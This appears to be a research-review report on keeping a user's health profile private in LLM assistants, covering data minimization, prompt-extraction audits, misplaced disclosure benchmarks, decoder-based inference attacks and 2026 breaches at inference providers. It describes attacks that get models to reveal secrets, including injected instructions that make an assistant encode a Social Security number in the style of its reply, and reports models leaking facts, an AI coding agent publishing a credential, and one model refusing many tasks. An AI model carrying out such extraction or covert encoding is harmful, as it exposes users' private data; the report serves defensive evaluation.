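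*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether personal facts help. People with experience in health care or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The researchers then put questions on both subjects to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the questions contained no personal facts, a judge model given the client's situation rated the answers for highly vulnerable clients about 3 on a seven-point safety scale, while a judge given no information about the client rated them 5.

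The researchers then added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, which closed about half the gap. For clients with low vulnerability, the answers were already safe and the facts made little difference. An average over all users would therefore understate how much personal context helps someone like Maria, who has a chronic illness, a drug allergy and a history of depression.

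It is unclear why half of the gap remained. The models may have needed more than five of the 14 fields in each client's profile, which would support providing a fuller profile. Or they may have had the important facts and failed to use them. *Safe for Whom?* can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not test all 14 fields together.

An older benchmark suggests that models' failure to act on the details they're given is at least part of the problem. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) put user profiles in the system message and tested whether models handled requests safely for each user. The best of 16 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 32 out of 100 for safety, and GPT-4o scored 21. Current models may do much better, but a deployer shouldn't assume that including Maria's allergy is enough. It should also instruct the model to check her allergies before answering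 any question about a new medicine, and test whether the model does so.

An assistant can also ask for context instead of relying on a stored profile. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four Google studies in which a total of 163 participants asked language models about their own health. Participants valued being asked for relevant details, even if this delayed the answer by several turns. Maria's assistant could ask whether she is allergic to any medicines. She would then disclose the allergy when it mattered, and she could correct an outdated or mistaken entry. But she might forget something or get tired of answering, so it seems safer to store a fact as important as a drug allergy and ask her to confirm it.

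### Sorting Maria's twelve facts

The evidence suggests dividing the facts by how a request uses them. Some change the advice, so the model has to read them. Others only appear in the finished text, and the software can insert them afterwards. A third group is used only by ordinary code. For example, a scheduler uses Maria's waking time to decide when to send the morning reminder, but the model that writes the reminder doesn't need it.

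The table applies this to five tasks. It uses the labels "redact", "abstract" and "retain", and adds two more. "Omit" means the model receives nothing, not even a placeholder, and "test" marks cases with plausible arguments on both sides.

| Fact | Morning reminder | Missed dose | New antibiotic | Low mood | Text asking her daughter to collect a refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Redact | Redact | Redact | Redact | Redact |
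| Daughter's name | Omit | Omit | Omit | Omit | Redact |
| Age | Omit | Omit | Abstract | Abstract | Omit |
| Type 2 diabetes | Omit | Retain | Retain | Test | Omit |
| Metformin dose | Redact | Retain | Retain | Test | Omit |
| Penicillin allergy | Omit | Omit | Retain | Omit | Omit |
| Past depression | Omit | Omit | Omit | Retain | Omit |
| Address | Omit | Omit | Omit | Abstract | Omit |
| Waking time | Omit | Test | Omit | Omit | Omit |
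| Phone number | Omit | Omit | Omit | Omit | Omit |
| Employer | Omit | Omit | Omit | Omit | Omit |
| Insurance number | Omit | Omit | Omit | Omit | Omit |

The model never needs seven of the twelve facts in exact form. When Maria says she feels hopeless, the right crisis line depends on where she lives, but her country is enough to identify it, so the model doesn't need her address. None of the five tasks requires her employer's name. If she worked night shifts, the model might need that detail, but still not the employer's name.

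Each of the four health facts is necessary for at least one task. This limits what minimization can achieve for an assistant like Maria's, because the most sensitive facts in her profile also affect the advice most. A deployer can permanently remove most of her identifiers, but it can only limit how often it sends the health facts. No task requires more than three exact values, even if every entry marked "test" is necessary.

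This sorting rests on judgment, and a pharmacist might change several entries. Kempermann and colleagues used a method that a deployer could copy. For each topic, they had ten professionals rank the 14 profile fields by their importance for safe advice, then combined the rankings. They also asked regular users of language models which facts they would most likely mention. On health topics, the two groups' top five shared 4.5 facts on average. This suggests that people have a fairly good idea of what matters, although they may not remember to mention it in practice.

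### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would compare whole designs on the same questions. A deployer could write invented patient profiles and a realistic mix of free-text questions, including some where the relevant fact isn't obvious, such as Maria's question about a glass of wine. A current model would answer each question under four conditions: with the full profile, with only the health facts, with the facts a gate selects, and with no profile but permission to ask. The gate would have to be a real one, so that the results reflect any relevant facts it misses. Clinicians would then grade the answers for safety and usefulness, seeing the patient's full record but not which condition produced each answer.

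The test would need to be fairly large because dangerous answers should be rare. A deployer would need about 2,300 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in unsafe answers from 1% to 2%, or fewer if every question appears in all four conditions. At three minutes per answer, grading all 9,200 answers would take 460 hours. That is expensive for a small startup, though not for a company with millions of users. The test would expose nobody's data because the patients are invented.

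A second round could remove one fact at a time to check the entries in the table. It should also remove some facts in pairs, such as the diabetes and the metformin, because each can stand in for the other.

If the answers based on the health facts alone were as good as those based on the full profile, the deployer could leave out the other eight facts without reducing answer quality. The comparison with the gate is harder to predict. If the gate produced as few unsafe answers as the full profile, retrieval would be the better design for Maria. If its misses led to more unsafe answers, the deployer should send the allergy and the other important health facts with every request that might involve medical advice, despite the extra exposure.

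## Does the model keep what it is told to itself?

Sending Maria's allergy with every medical request is reasonable only if nobody else learns of it from the model's answers. Others could learn it in three ways. In extraction, someone gets the model to reveal text that the deployer hid in its context. In misplaced disclosure, the model puts a fact into a message whose reader shouldn't have it, without being attacked. In inference, a reader deduces the fact from other features of the text, though the model never mentions it. The evidence is broadest for extraction, but misplaced disclosure is probably the larger risk for an assistant like Maria's.

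### Extraction

In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) describe NEVAN, an audit of nearly every text model that the marketplace OpenRouter listed on October 6, 2026. Each of the 363 models received a system prompt with a secret 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to get the code through ordinary chat messages. It succeeded with 296 of the 346 models it could test (86%). The other 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio. Most of the successful attacks took a single message, and more than half involved a language other than English.

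The researchers counted a model as leaking if it revealed the code even once, so the results don't distinguish a model that reveals it in one conversation out of a hundred from one that reveals it every time. For many models, though, leaks can't be very rare, because the first technique alone worked on 116 of them and the researchers did not systematically repeat attempts.

The models that withstood the audit include Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the GPT models from 5.5 to 6.1, Gemini 3.6 to 3.8 Flash, and Grok 4.6 and 4.7. The team obtained only one more code in about 2,700 further conversations, mostly with models that had withstood the audit. Slightly older models from the same companies failed, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Many open models failed too, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also powered the attacking agent. A deployer that picks a model mainly for its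 price could easily end up with one that leaks. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that the 50 models that withstood the audit might still fail against untried techniques.

The code was a random string that the system prompt described only as secret. This made success easy to check, but it limits what the audit shows about health data, because a model might be more likely or less likely to reveal a diagnosis than a meaningless code. *PrivDrift* (2026) tested whether three models would later reveal secrets that a user had mentioned. The models withheld Social Security and credit card numbers far more often than email addresses and phone numbers. This suggests that they react to familiar formats, which a health detail such as a penicillin allergy doesn't have.

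A health fact can also leak without appearing word for word. If the assistant warns a stranger that Maria must avoid amoxicillin, it has revealed her allergy. NEVAN counted only exact copies of the code, so it would miss such answers. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) analyzed a set of responses by meaning. Exact matching found 88 leaks in that set but missed 12 others that still gave away something useful.

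A deployer can try to detect extraction as it happens. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter, AdvGuard, that checks each message for signs of extraction before the model receives it. AdvGuard also compares the messages in a session, because attackers often reword the same request many times. It caught 91% to 100% of attacks in mixed traffic and flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. With AdvGuard in place, two automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies obtained exact copies of the protected text at most 1% of the time.

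A false-alarm rate of 3.4% is high for a medical assistant. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, the filter would block about 34 harmless queries for each attack, possibly including Maria's question about amoxicillin. AdvGuard also doesn't cover attacks that arrive in documents or through tools. Leaving unnecessary facts out of the prompt, as OWASP advises, avoids both problems.

NEVAN also differs from Maria's situation because its models were instructed in the system prompt to keep the code from the person they were talking to, whereas Maria's deployer wants the assistant to discuss her allergy with her. Her privacy depends more on whether the model can tell who should receive a fact.

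### Misplaced disclosure

Assistants increasingly write to other people on a user's behalf, and a fact that belongs in one message may not belong in another. Maria's pharmacist needs to know about her allergy, but her landlord doesn't. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models can make this distinction. It uses ten invented people with an average of 147 attributes each, covering health, money, legal trouble, relationships and other parts of life. It pairs each person with about 46 tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying to a loan officer for a loan.

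To label each pair of attribute and task, the researchers then had GPT-5 play three people with different attitudes to privacy: one who distrusts organizations that ask for data, one who weighs the benefits against the intrusion, and one who is mostly unconcerned. Each persona judged each pair ten times. The researchers used a label only when all the judgments agreed, so sharing an attribute counts as a violation only if even the unconcerned persona would have withheld it. On average, a task had about 7 attributes that the message needed and 84 that it should leave out. The rest were ambiguous and did not affect the scores.

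Each tested model received all of a person's attributes and wrote the message for each task five times. Another model checked which attributes the messages stated in full.

| Model | Attributes revealed at least once where they didn't belong | Necessary attributes shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
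| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The violation rates are high partly because of how the benchmark counts. An attribute counts as a violation if it appears even once, in any of the five versions of any message where it doesn't belong. The average attribute was off limits in about 26 tasks, which gave a model 130 chances to reveal it. If the probability of revealing it is *p* each time, the probability of at least one leak is

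1 − (1 − *p*)^130

A *p* of only 0.22% gives 25%, which is GPT-5's score, and 0.9% gives 69%, which is Qwen3 32B's. These are rough equivalents, because real leaks are not spread this evenly. But each message had 84 attributes to leave out, so even at 0.22% per attribute, about one message in six would contain something it shouldn't.

Some leaks were serious. One message gave a company's benefits office the case number of a divorce, and another told a landlord that the tenant's nursing license was suspended. The models often kept to the relevant area of life but shared the wrong details from it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 82% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14% of the financial facts it should have left out.

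Mireshghallah and colleagues also kept the number of necessary attributes in memory constant while gradually adding inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while the share of necessary facts in its messages stayed about the same. This is some of the most direct evidence for data minimization, because the extra facts increased the risk without improving the messages. Telling GPT-5 to include only what was necessary also reduced violations, but it made the model omit facts that the message needed.

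The benchmark has some weaknesses. GPT-5 supplied the labels and was also one of the models tested, which may have improved its score. The people are invented, and Maria's profile has only twelve facts that a model could share inappropriately, rather than 147. The models are also old, but newer ones have not clearly solved the problem. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents that operate a computer for the user. Among those that completed more than three quarters of their tasks, the share of attempted tasks with a leak ranged from 14% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 19% of all scenarios, partly because it refused 42% of them. It leaked in 32% of the tasks it attempted.

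### When two assistants talk

An assistant may also negotiate with another assistant, for example to arrange a delivery with a pharmacy's agent. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) turned CIMemories into 4,410 such dialogues. One agent has a user's memories and starts the conversation. The other plays the recipient, such as a psychiatrist or a landlord, and has its own memories. The researchers tested seven open models, none with more than 70 billion parameters.

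Over six turns, the agents disclosed on average about 1% to 4% of the attributes they should have withheld. These figures are much lower than those in CIMemories because they measure the share that leaks in a single dialogue, whereas CIMemories counts every attribute that leaks in any task. The models that shared more of the necessary facts generally leaked more. Llama 3.1 8B leaked the least, but shared only about a quarter of what its tasks required.

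Longer conversations leaked more for some models. For a small Qwen model that reasons before answering, the leakage rate tripled from 1.6% with one turn to 4.9% with six. The paper emphasizes this result, but its figures show no increase for a larger Qwen model and a 40% increase for Llama 3.1 8B. For almost every model, the leakage rate per turn peaked in the first or second turn and then declined, so limiting the length of conversations would still leave the turns that leak the most.

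A privacy instruction reduced leakage by about 61% on average and barely affected task performance, though some models hardly improved. An instruction to complete the task no matter what increased leakage by 39%. Someone deploying a sales or booking agent might well write a similar instruction without thinking about privacy.

### Fine-tuning can undo a model's discretion

Many deployers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the behavior they want. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model much worse at keeping information within the contexts where it belongs. They wrote 3,000 office requests and two equally useful answers to each, one in which the assistant looked through the user's emails and files without asking and one in which it asked for permission first. None of the answers violated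 anyone's privacy, since a personal assistant may reasonably read its user's email.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of six models on each set and tested them on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 situations in which an agent has to decide what to share. Accuracy fell by an average of 70% in the models that had learned to look without asking, with the largest drop, 98%, in GPT-4o mini. Scores on CIMemories fell by 15%. The models that had learned to ask first lost less than 1.5%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drops.

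Ordinary training data had a similar but smaller effect. Fine-tuning two models on a public collection of empathetic conversations reduced their accuracy on PrivacyLens by 20% and 24%, and customer-support conversations reduced it by 17% and 19%. Grade-school math problems had almost no effect. Adding irrelevant personal details to the empathetic conversations made the damage worse.

A health company would very likely want its assistant to sound warm, and might fine-tune it on empathetic conversations. Its usual tests probably wouldn't reveal the problem. In the study, scores on a test of harmful behavior changed by at most 2%, and common-sense reasoning stayed the same or improved. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be less affected, but a deployer should run its own privacy test after any fine-tuning.

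Training can also reduce inappropriate disclosure. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents SelfCI, a method that teaches a model to separate the information a task needs from the information the model should withhold. Over 48 tasks from CIMemories, a small Qwen model trained this way revealed fewer than 5% of the attributes inappropriately, compared with about 26% for the untrained model and 21% for an earlier method. A deployer can use this method only with a model it can train.

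### Inference from harmless text

A model's answers can depend on a secret even when they don't state it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a guessing game. A challenger puts a secret into a model's context. The attacker sends the model a limited number of ordinary requests, reads the replies and guesses the secret. Before the game, the attacker practices on the same public model with secrets she chooses. She collects thousands of replies and trains a small model, called a decoder, to connect patterns in the replies with the secrets that were in context.

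The researchers played this game with eight commercial models, each with a number in its system prompt and an instruction never to reveal it. Direct requests produced no leaks in 160 attempts, but the decoders recovered two-digit secrets perfectly from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered the exact number 82% of the time from Opus and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% by chance. Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more.

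A likely explanation is that the models avoid the number they have to protect. Suppose a model must keep the number 47 secret and produces 1,000 random numbers from 00 to 99. Each number should appear about ten times, so if 47 never appears, an attacker can infer that it is the secret. Real models don't choose numbers evenly, which is one reason the attacker needs a trained decoder.

Across the eight models, those that avoided their secret more also leaked it more (a rank correlation of 0.95). But the correlation comes mainly from the gap between the models that leak and those that hardly do. Opus avoided its secret less than GPT-5.4 did and still leaked more, so avoidance is probably not the whole explanation. In another test, the researchers used single-digit secrets and requests from real chats, then deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder still recovered the secret from Opus's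 replies 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the wording itself must have carried some information.

The attack works only if the attacker knows which model the deployer uses and how long the secret is. The deployer's instruction must also single out the value to protect, because the attack did no better than chance on other numbers in the same context. Requests for numbers of the right length leaked most, while open-ended writing revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets.

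The 82% is also a best case, from an attack in which each request built on the digits already guessed. In a separate test, apparently without this step, the researchers hid four-digit secrets among other numbers in a memory file. They recovered the exact number 0.3% of the time from Opus and 1.2% from Gemini. Those rates are far above chance but too low to be much use against one person.

Preparing the four-digit attack on Opus cost about $5,000. The attacker pays this only once, because the same decoder works against every user of the model.

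### Memories that leave traces in ordinary messages

Maria's profile consists mostly of facts, not short numbers, so another experiment by Fairoze and colleagues is closer to her case. They took 15 memories from one invented person in CIMemories and gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random subset of them each time it wrote a message. A trained classifier then predicted from the message whether a particular memory had been in the context.

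The classifier detected 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent. The difference between the two rates, 0.319, measures how much better it did than guessing. A language model that looked only for explicit mentions scored 0.058. In one case, Opus wrote an email explaining changes in a worker's productivity. The email did not mention adoption, but the classifier detected that the context had included a memory of reading two books about adoption.

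An attacker could not learn much about one person this way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users have a past depression in their profiles. At those rates, the classifier would flag 64 of them and 287 of the others, so only 18% of those flagged would have the condition. At a stricter setting that the researchers also report, it would flag about 14 people correctly and 22 wrongly. About 39% of those flagged would then have the condition, compared with 10% of people picked at random, and an insurer or employer that reads many messages might find that useful. But the experiment covered only one profile, so it doesn't show whether a classifier trained on one person's memories would work on another's.

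### How a stricter instruction can backfire

Many deployers would respond by telling the model more firmly to keep the facts confidential. Fairoze's team tested five ways of wording or placing that instruction, using two-digit secrets. The table gives the share of digits the decoder recovered, compared with 0.1 for guessing.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
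| Long formal policy | 0.643 | 0.618 | 0.683 |
| Firm instruction, secret placed last | 0.467 | 0.491 | 0.712 |
| Standard firm instruction | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.703 |
| One short sentence | 0.054 | 0.170 | 0.695 |
| Memory file with a general note | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.656 |

With Opus, replacing a short request for privacy with a long policy raised recovery from 0.054 to 0.643. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, but Gemini leaked heavily under every wording. The researchers attribute the increase to the model avoiding the number more strictly when the instruction is more forceful.

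The short instruction is probably less safe than the comparison suggests. The researchers trained the decoder only on replies under the standard instruction. An attacker who guessed that the deployer used a short instruction could train a decoder for it and might do better. Each result also comes from only ten secrets and a single run.

These results seem to conflict with *Loose Lips*, where a privacy instruction worked. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's leakage on PrivacyLens fell from 37% to 25% when it was instructed to reason about whether sharing each detail would fit the situation. But the instructions in both papers told the models to think about the recipient, and the tests counted facts that the models stated openly. The instructions that backfired named one value and forbade any trace of it, and the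 attackers looked for subtler signs.

A short, general instruction to consider who will read a message probably helps, but a long policy specifically about Maria's depression might make it easier to infer. A deployer who considers a fact sensitive enough to need its own policy should first ask whether the model needs the fact at all.

### When the user is the only reader

Nearly all of these studies assume a reader who shouldn't have the information. Maria is usually the only reader of her assistant's output, and she loses no privacy if it prints her own profile. NEVAN's 296 successes are therefore weak evidence of danger to her as long as nobody else can reach the assistant.

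Someone who picks up Maria's unlocked phone can just ask which medicines she takes, and the model will answer because it can't identify who is typing. A screen lock or a separate PIN for health questions would help more than any wording in the system prompt. Reminders can also appear on a locked screen, where a colleague might read them, so the assistant should write "Time for your morning tablet" without naming metformin.

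Outsiders can also give the model instructions through text it reads for Maria. The banking-agent study showed that planted instructions can make an agent send out personal data, and Fairoze and colleagues found that a more elaborate form of this attack works on newer models. They gave a personal assistant a file containing a nine-digit Social Security number. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed the number when asked for it directly. The researchers then used injected instructions to make the assistant encode the digits in the style of its reply, and they recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini.

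Opus also wrote the number in plain text in 69 of the 70 trials, so an output filter that searches for the exact number might have stopped many of its leaks. The filter would have missed Gemini's leaks because Gemini never wrote the number in plain text.

The people most likely to receive one of Maria's facts by accident are those the assistant writes to. She might ask it to text her daughter about a refill, to email her employer about a day off or to answer a question from the pharmacy. Every such message is a small version of a CIMemories task. The passive guessing attack needs something similar, because the attacker has to exchange messages with the assistant or collect its writing. A pill reminder that talks only to Maria gives an outsider almost no material to work with. (The deployer and the inference provider don't need to infer anything, since they already have the prompt.)

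The deployer can therefore prevent many disclosures by handling messages to other people separately. When Maria asks for a text to her daughter, the software can send the model a fresh request with placeholders for the two names and no health facts. It should also leave out the earlier conversation, which may mention her diabetes or her depression. The model then has no health details to include by mistake. This won't work for a message to the pharmacist, which may need to mention her allergy, but Maria can read that message before she sends it.

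Maria's profile contains her daughter's name, and the assistant may save more about her daughter over time from what Maria says. When Maria reads those facts, she is seeing someone else's data. A deployer that relies on the argument that users see only their own data should therefore keep facts about relatives out of the profile.

### Testing with realistic facts

None of the existing studies tests current models on realistic facts from more than one profile. NEVAN covers current models but uses a meaningless code, while CIMemories uses realistic facts but tests older models. The memory experiment by Fairoze and colleagues uses realistic facts and a fairly recent model, but only one profile.

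Zoppi Serpa and colleagues propose repeating their audit with meaningful secrets, such as personal or financial data, and trying each technique several times on each model. For a deployer like Maria's, the most useful version would put a random code, an insurance number, an allergy and a history of depression in the same profile, and count paraphrases and hints as well as exact copies. If the models protected the history of depression much better than the code, NEVAN's figure would overstate the risk to health data. The test should use the deployer's actual instructions, because their wording affects the result so much.

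To measure misplaced disclosure, a deployer needs to count leaks per message. Suppose 100,000 users each have the assistant write one message a week to somebody else. A leak in one message out of 1,000 would mean 5,200 leaks a year. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the deployer would need about 3,000 test messages without a single leak. It could run the test with the full profile, with only the health facts, and with only the facts a gate selects, to measure how much each reduction helps. The test would use invented users, so the deployer could repeat it after every fine-tuning run or change of model.

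Tests of inference should train the classifier on some invented people and evaluate it on others. If it did no better than chance on the second group, an attacker would have to build a new classifier for each victim, which would rarely be worth the effort. If it worked on them, any company that received enough messages from an assistant could start sorting the senders by their health.

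## Do the companies that handle the prompt keep it safe?

The inference provider can read Maria's whole prompt, and so can any company that relays it. In 2026, outsiders repeatedly obtained prompts from such companies, including some that the sender had marked for zero data retention (ZDR).

### Who can read one request

Suppose Maria asks about amoxicillin and the deployer sends her full profile with the question. To save money, the deployer uses a gateway, a company that forwards requests to many inference providers through a single connection. The gateway passes the request to a reseller, which passes it to the provider that runs the model.

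| Step | Who has access | What they can read |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's phone or browser | Advertising and analytics companies whose trackers are in the app | In some apps, the title, web address or text of the conversation |
| Deployer's server | The deployer's staff | The profile, the system prompt and the conversation |
| Gateway | The gateway company | The whole request and the answer |
| Reseller | The seller, which may be one person | The whole request and the answer |
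| Inference provider | The provider, and anyone who breaks in | The whole request and the answer |
| Stored logs | The provider's staff and contractors, and courts | Whatever the provider kept |

Encryption protects the request as it travels between companies, but each company decrypts it before passing it on. If a gateway, a reseller and a provider each had an independent 2% chance of leaking Maria's data in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would leak it would be almost 6%.

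The deployer can avoid the gateway and the reseller by dealing directly with a provider, but the prompt still passes through the deployer's own server. That server may be the weak point, as it was when children's conversations with an AI toy were exposed.

### Trackers in the chat window

Many websites and apps include trackers, small programs that report users' activity to advertising and analytics companies. Trackers commonly report the address and title of the page. Chat services often title a page after the conversation, so a tracker may report a title such as "Amoxicillin with penicillin allergy".

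Researchers at Stony Brook University examined 42 chat platforms and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to trackers. Nine leaked the exact text of users' prompts.

Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, studied fewer services but included phone apps, testing the websites of nine prominent services and the Android apps of the eight that had one. Every service used at least one outside advertising or tracking company, and the researchers counted 44 in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies. These sites and apps often sent an identifier that stays the same over time, which lets a tracker connect several conversations to one person.

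Leaking a conversation's link can be worse than leaking its title, because several services let anyone with the link open the conversation. A tracker that received the link could therefore access all of it. Some trackers started only after the user accepted non-essential cookies.

Both studies concern users' conversations, not system prompts. Trackers run on the user's device, while the deployer normally adds the system prompt and the profile later, on its own server. A stored fact could still reach a tracker if the assistant mentions it in an answer and the software includes it in the conversation's title. A tracker could learn of Maria's allergy this way even though she never typed it.

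This is the easiest problem on the prompt's path for a deployer to fix. The deployer can leave trackers out of the chat window and give conversations neutral titles, and neither step affects the model's answers.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

Outsiders usually can't see what happens to a prompt after it leaves the deployer. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the American security company Dragos worked around this from July to November 2026. Its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained web links and login credentials that appeared nowhere else, including keys to accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

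*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the use of planted links and keys, which security researchers call canaries. The keys worked, but the accounts behind them were empty. If someone opened a link or tried a key, Dragos could look up which prompt it came from and where that prompt had been sent.

The canaries revealed break-ins at three inference providers, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The earliest began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, intruders stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, each used in only one request.

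The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before a model ran. This suggests that the intruder was copying traffic as it arrived and didn't need the provider to store it. The intruder tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and attempted to add new users. A single rented server used keys stolen from two of the three providers, so one attacker apparently had access to both.

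In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had been marked for zero data retention (ZDR), according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, pointed out that a privacy setting can't stop an intruder who already has access to the provider's systems. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos concluded that the intruders almost certainly copied those too.

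Sellers on one marketplace for AI models collected customers' prompts without breaking in. They offered the lowest prices to attract requests, then logged them. The sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in.

A deployer might send data to such a seller without knowing it. One of the stolen keys had passed through a different gateway, which quietly forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace. The gateway's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify.

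The test also showed that some companies used the contents of prompts. A Chinese AI lab opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October, including about two thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". It also opened links from prompts that Dragos sent to American companies that resell its models, so those prompts were reaching the lab. A large American provider was still visiting one secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

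Dragos sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about this kind of theft. But several of the companies involved have confirmed parts of the story. Together AI, an American inference provider, disclosed on November 21 that an outsider had downloaded samples of its customers' prompts. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected the samples for software testing, mainly on four days in June and July, and stored them in a private repository. An AI coding agent then published a credential that gave access to the repository. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

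Intruders have also obtained real conversations. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how the second security incident at the inference provider Fireworks AI exposed some chats from the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking program. Like Maria, Notion's users were dealing with one company while another ran the model.

### How OpenRouter and MiniMax responded

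OpenRouter, a large gateway, carried traffic to some of the affected providers. On November 22 it announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some of the 125 belonged to providers the researchers had flagged and that the company removed others as a precaution, so not all of them necessarily leaked data. The researchers found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

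OpenRouter notified the customers who might be affected. It is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, and is checking whether providers forward requests to anyone else. Endpoints that lost ZDR status must pass validation to regain it. By December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed.

This was a reasonably strong response, but it also shows that the ZDR label had been unreliable. Until November, deployers that restricted their traffic to ZDR endpoints were relying on a list from which OpenRouter then had to remove 125 entries. The company found out about the problem only after outside researchers had run a test for months.

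OpenRouter emailed customers to warn that third parties might have read their prompts to models from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, and the models' answers. Someone had opened test links 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them, according to the Korean news report *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026). On November 26, Reuters identified MiniMax as the lab in Dragos's report.

MiniMax had published an explanation two days earlier. It said that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ones marked ZDR, saved the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the saved links. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

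Security software often opens links to check for malicious pages, so the explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for two events. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Later, a program on another company's cloud tried to copy private software repositories mentioned in prompts sent to MiniMax's models. MiniMax did not comment on either event, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

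Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so it concluded that whoever posted the link was reading a saved copy of the full prompt. But MiniMax's security logs also contained links, and a person with access to those logs could have posted one without seeing the rest of the prompt. The difference matters to Maria because a saved copy of her prompt would hold all twelve facts, while a log of links would hold nothing about her unless she had pasted one in, perhaps to her clinic's website.

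Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax without waiting for confirmation. It told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of the models as exposed. Such a warning helps with passwords and AWS keys, which customers can replace, but not with personal details such as Maria's medical history.

### Reviewers and courts

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the news site 404 Media. The reviewers don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. This summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live.

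Such a summary is a kind of user profile, so a reviewer reading an unrelated question can also see facts that ChatGPT has saved about the person who asked it. OpenAI first removes personal information with its Privacy Filter model, which would probably replace Maria's name but leave the mentions of her diabetes and depression. The reviewer would then know about her health but not her name. This is much less harmful than if they knew both, but most users still don't expect it.

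Other companies use human reviewers too. Anthropic confirmed that people review conversations from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and said it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. These practices apply to the companies' own chat products. Whether anyone reviews requests from Maria's assistant depends on the deployer's contract with the provider, which she can't see.

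Courts can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted the logs as evidence. The order also covered logs from companies that used OpenAI's models in their own products, unless they had a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement.

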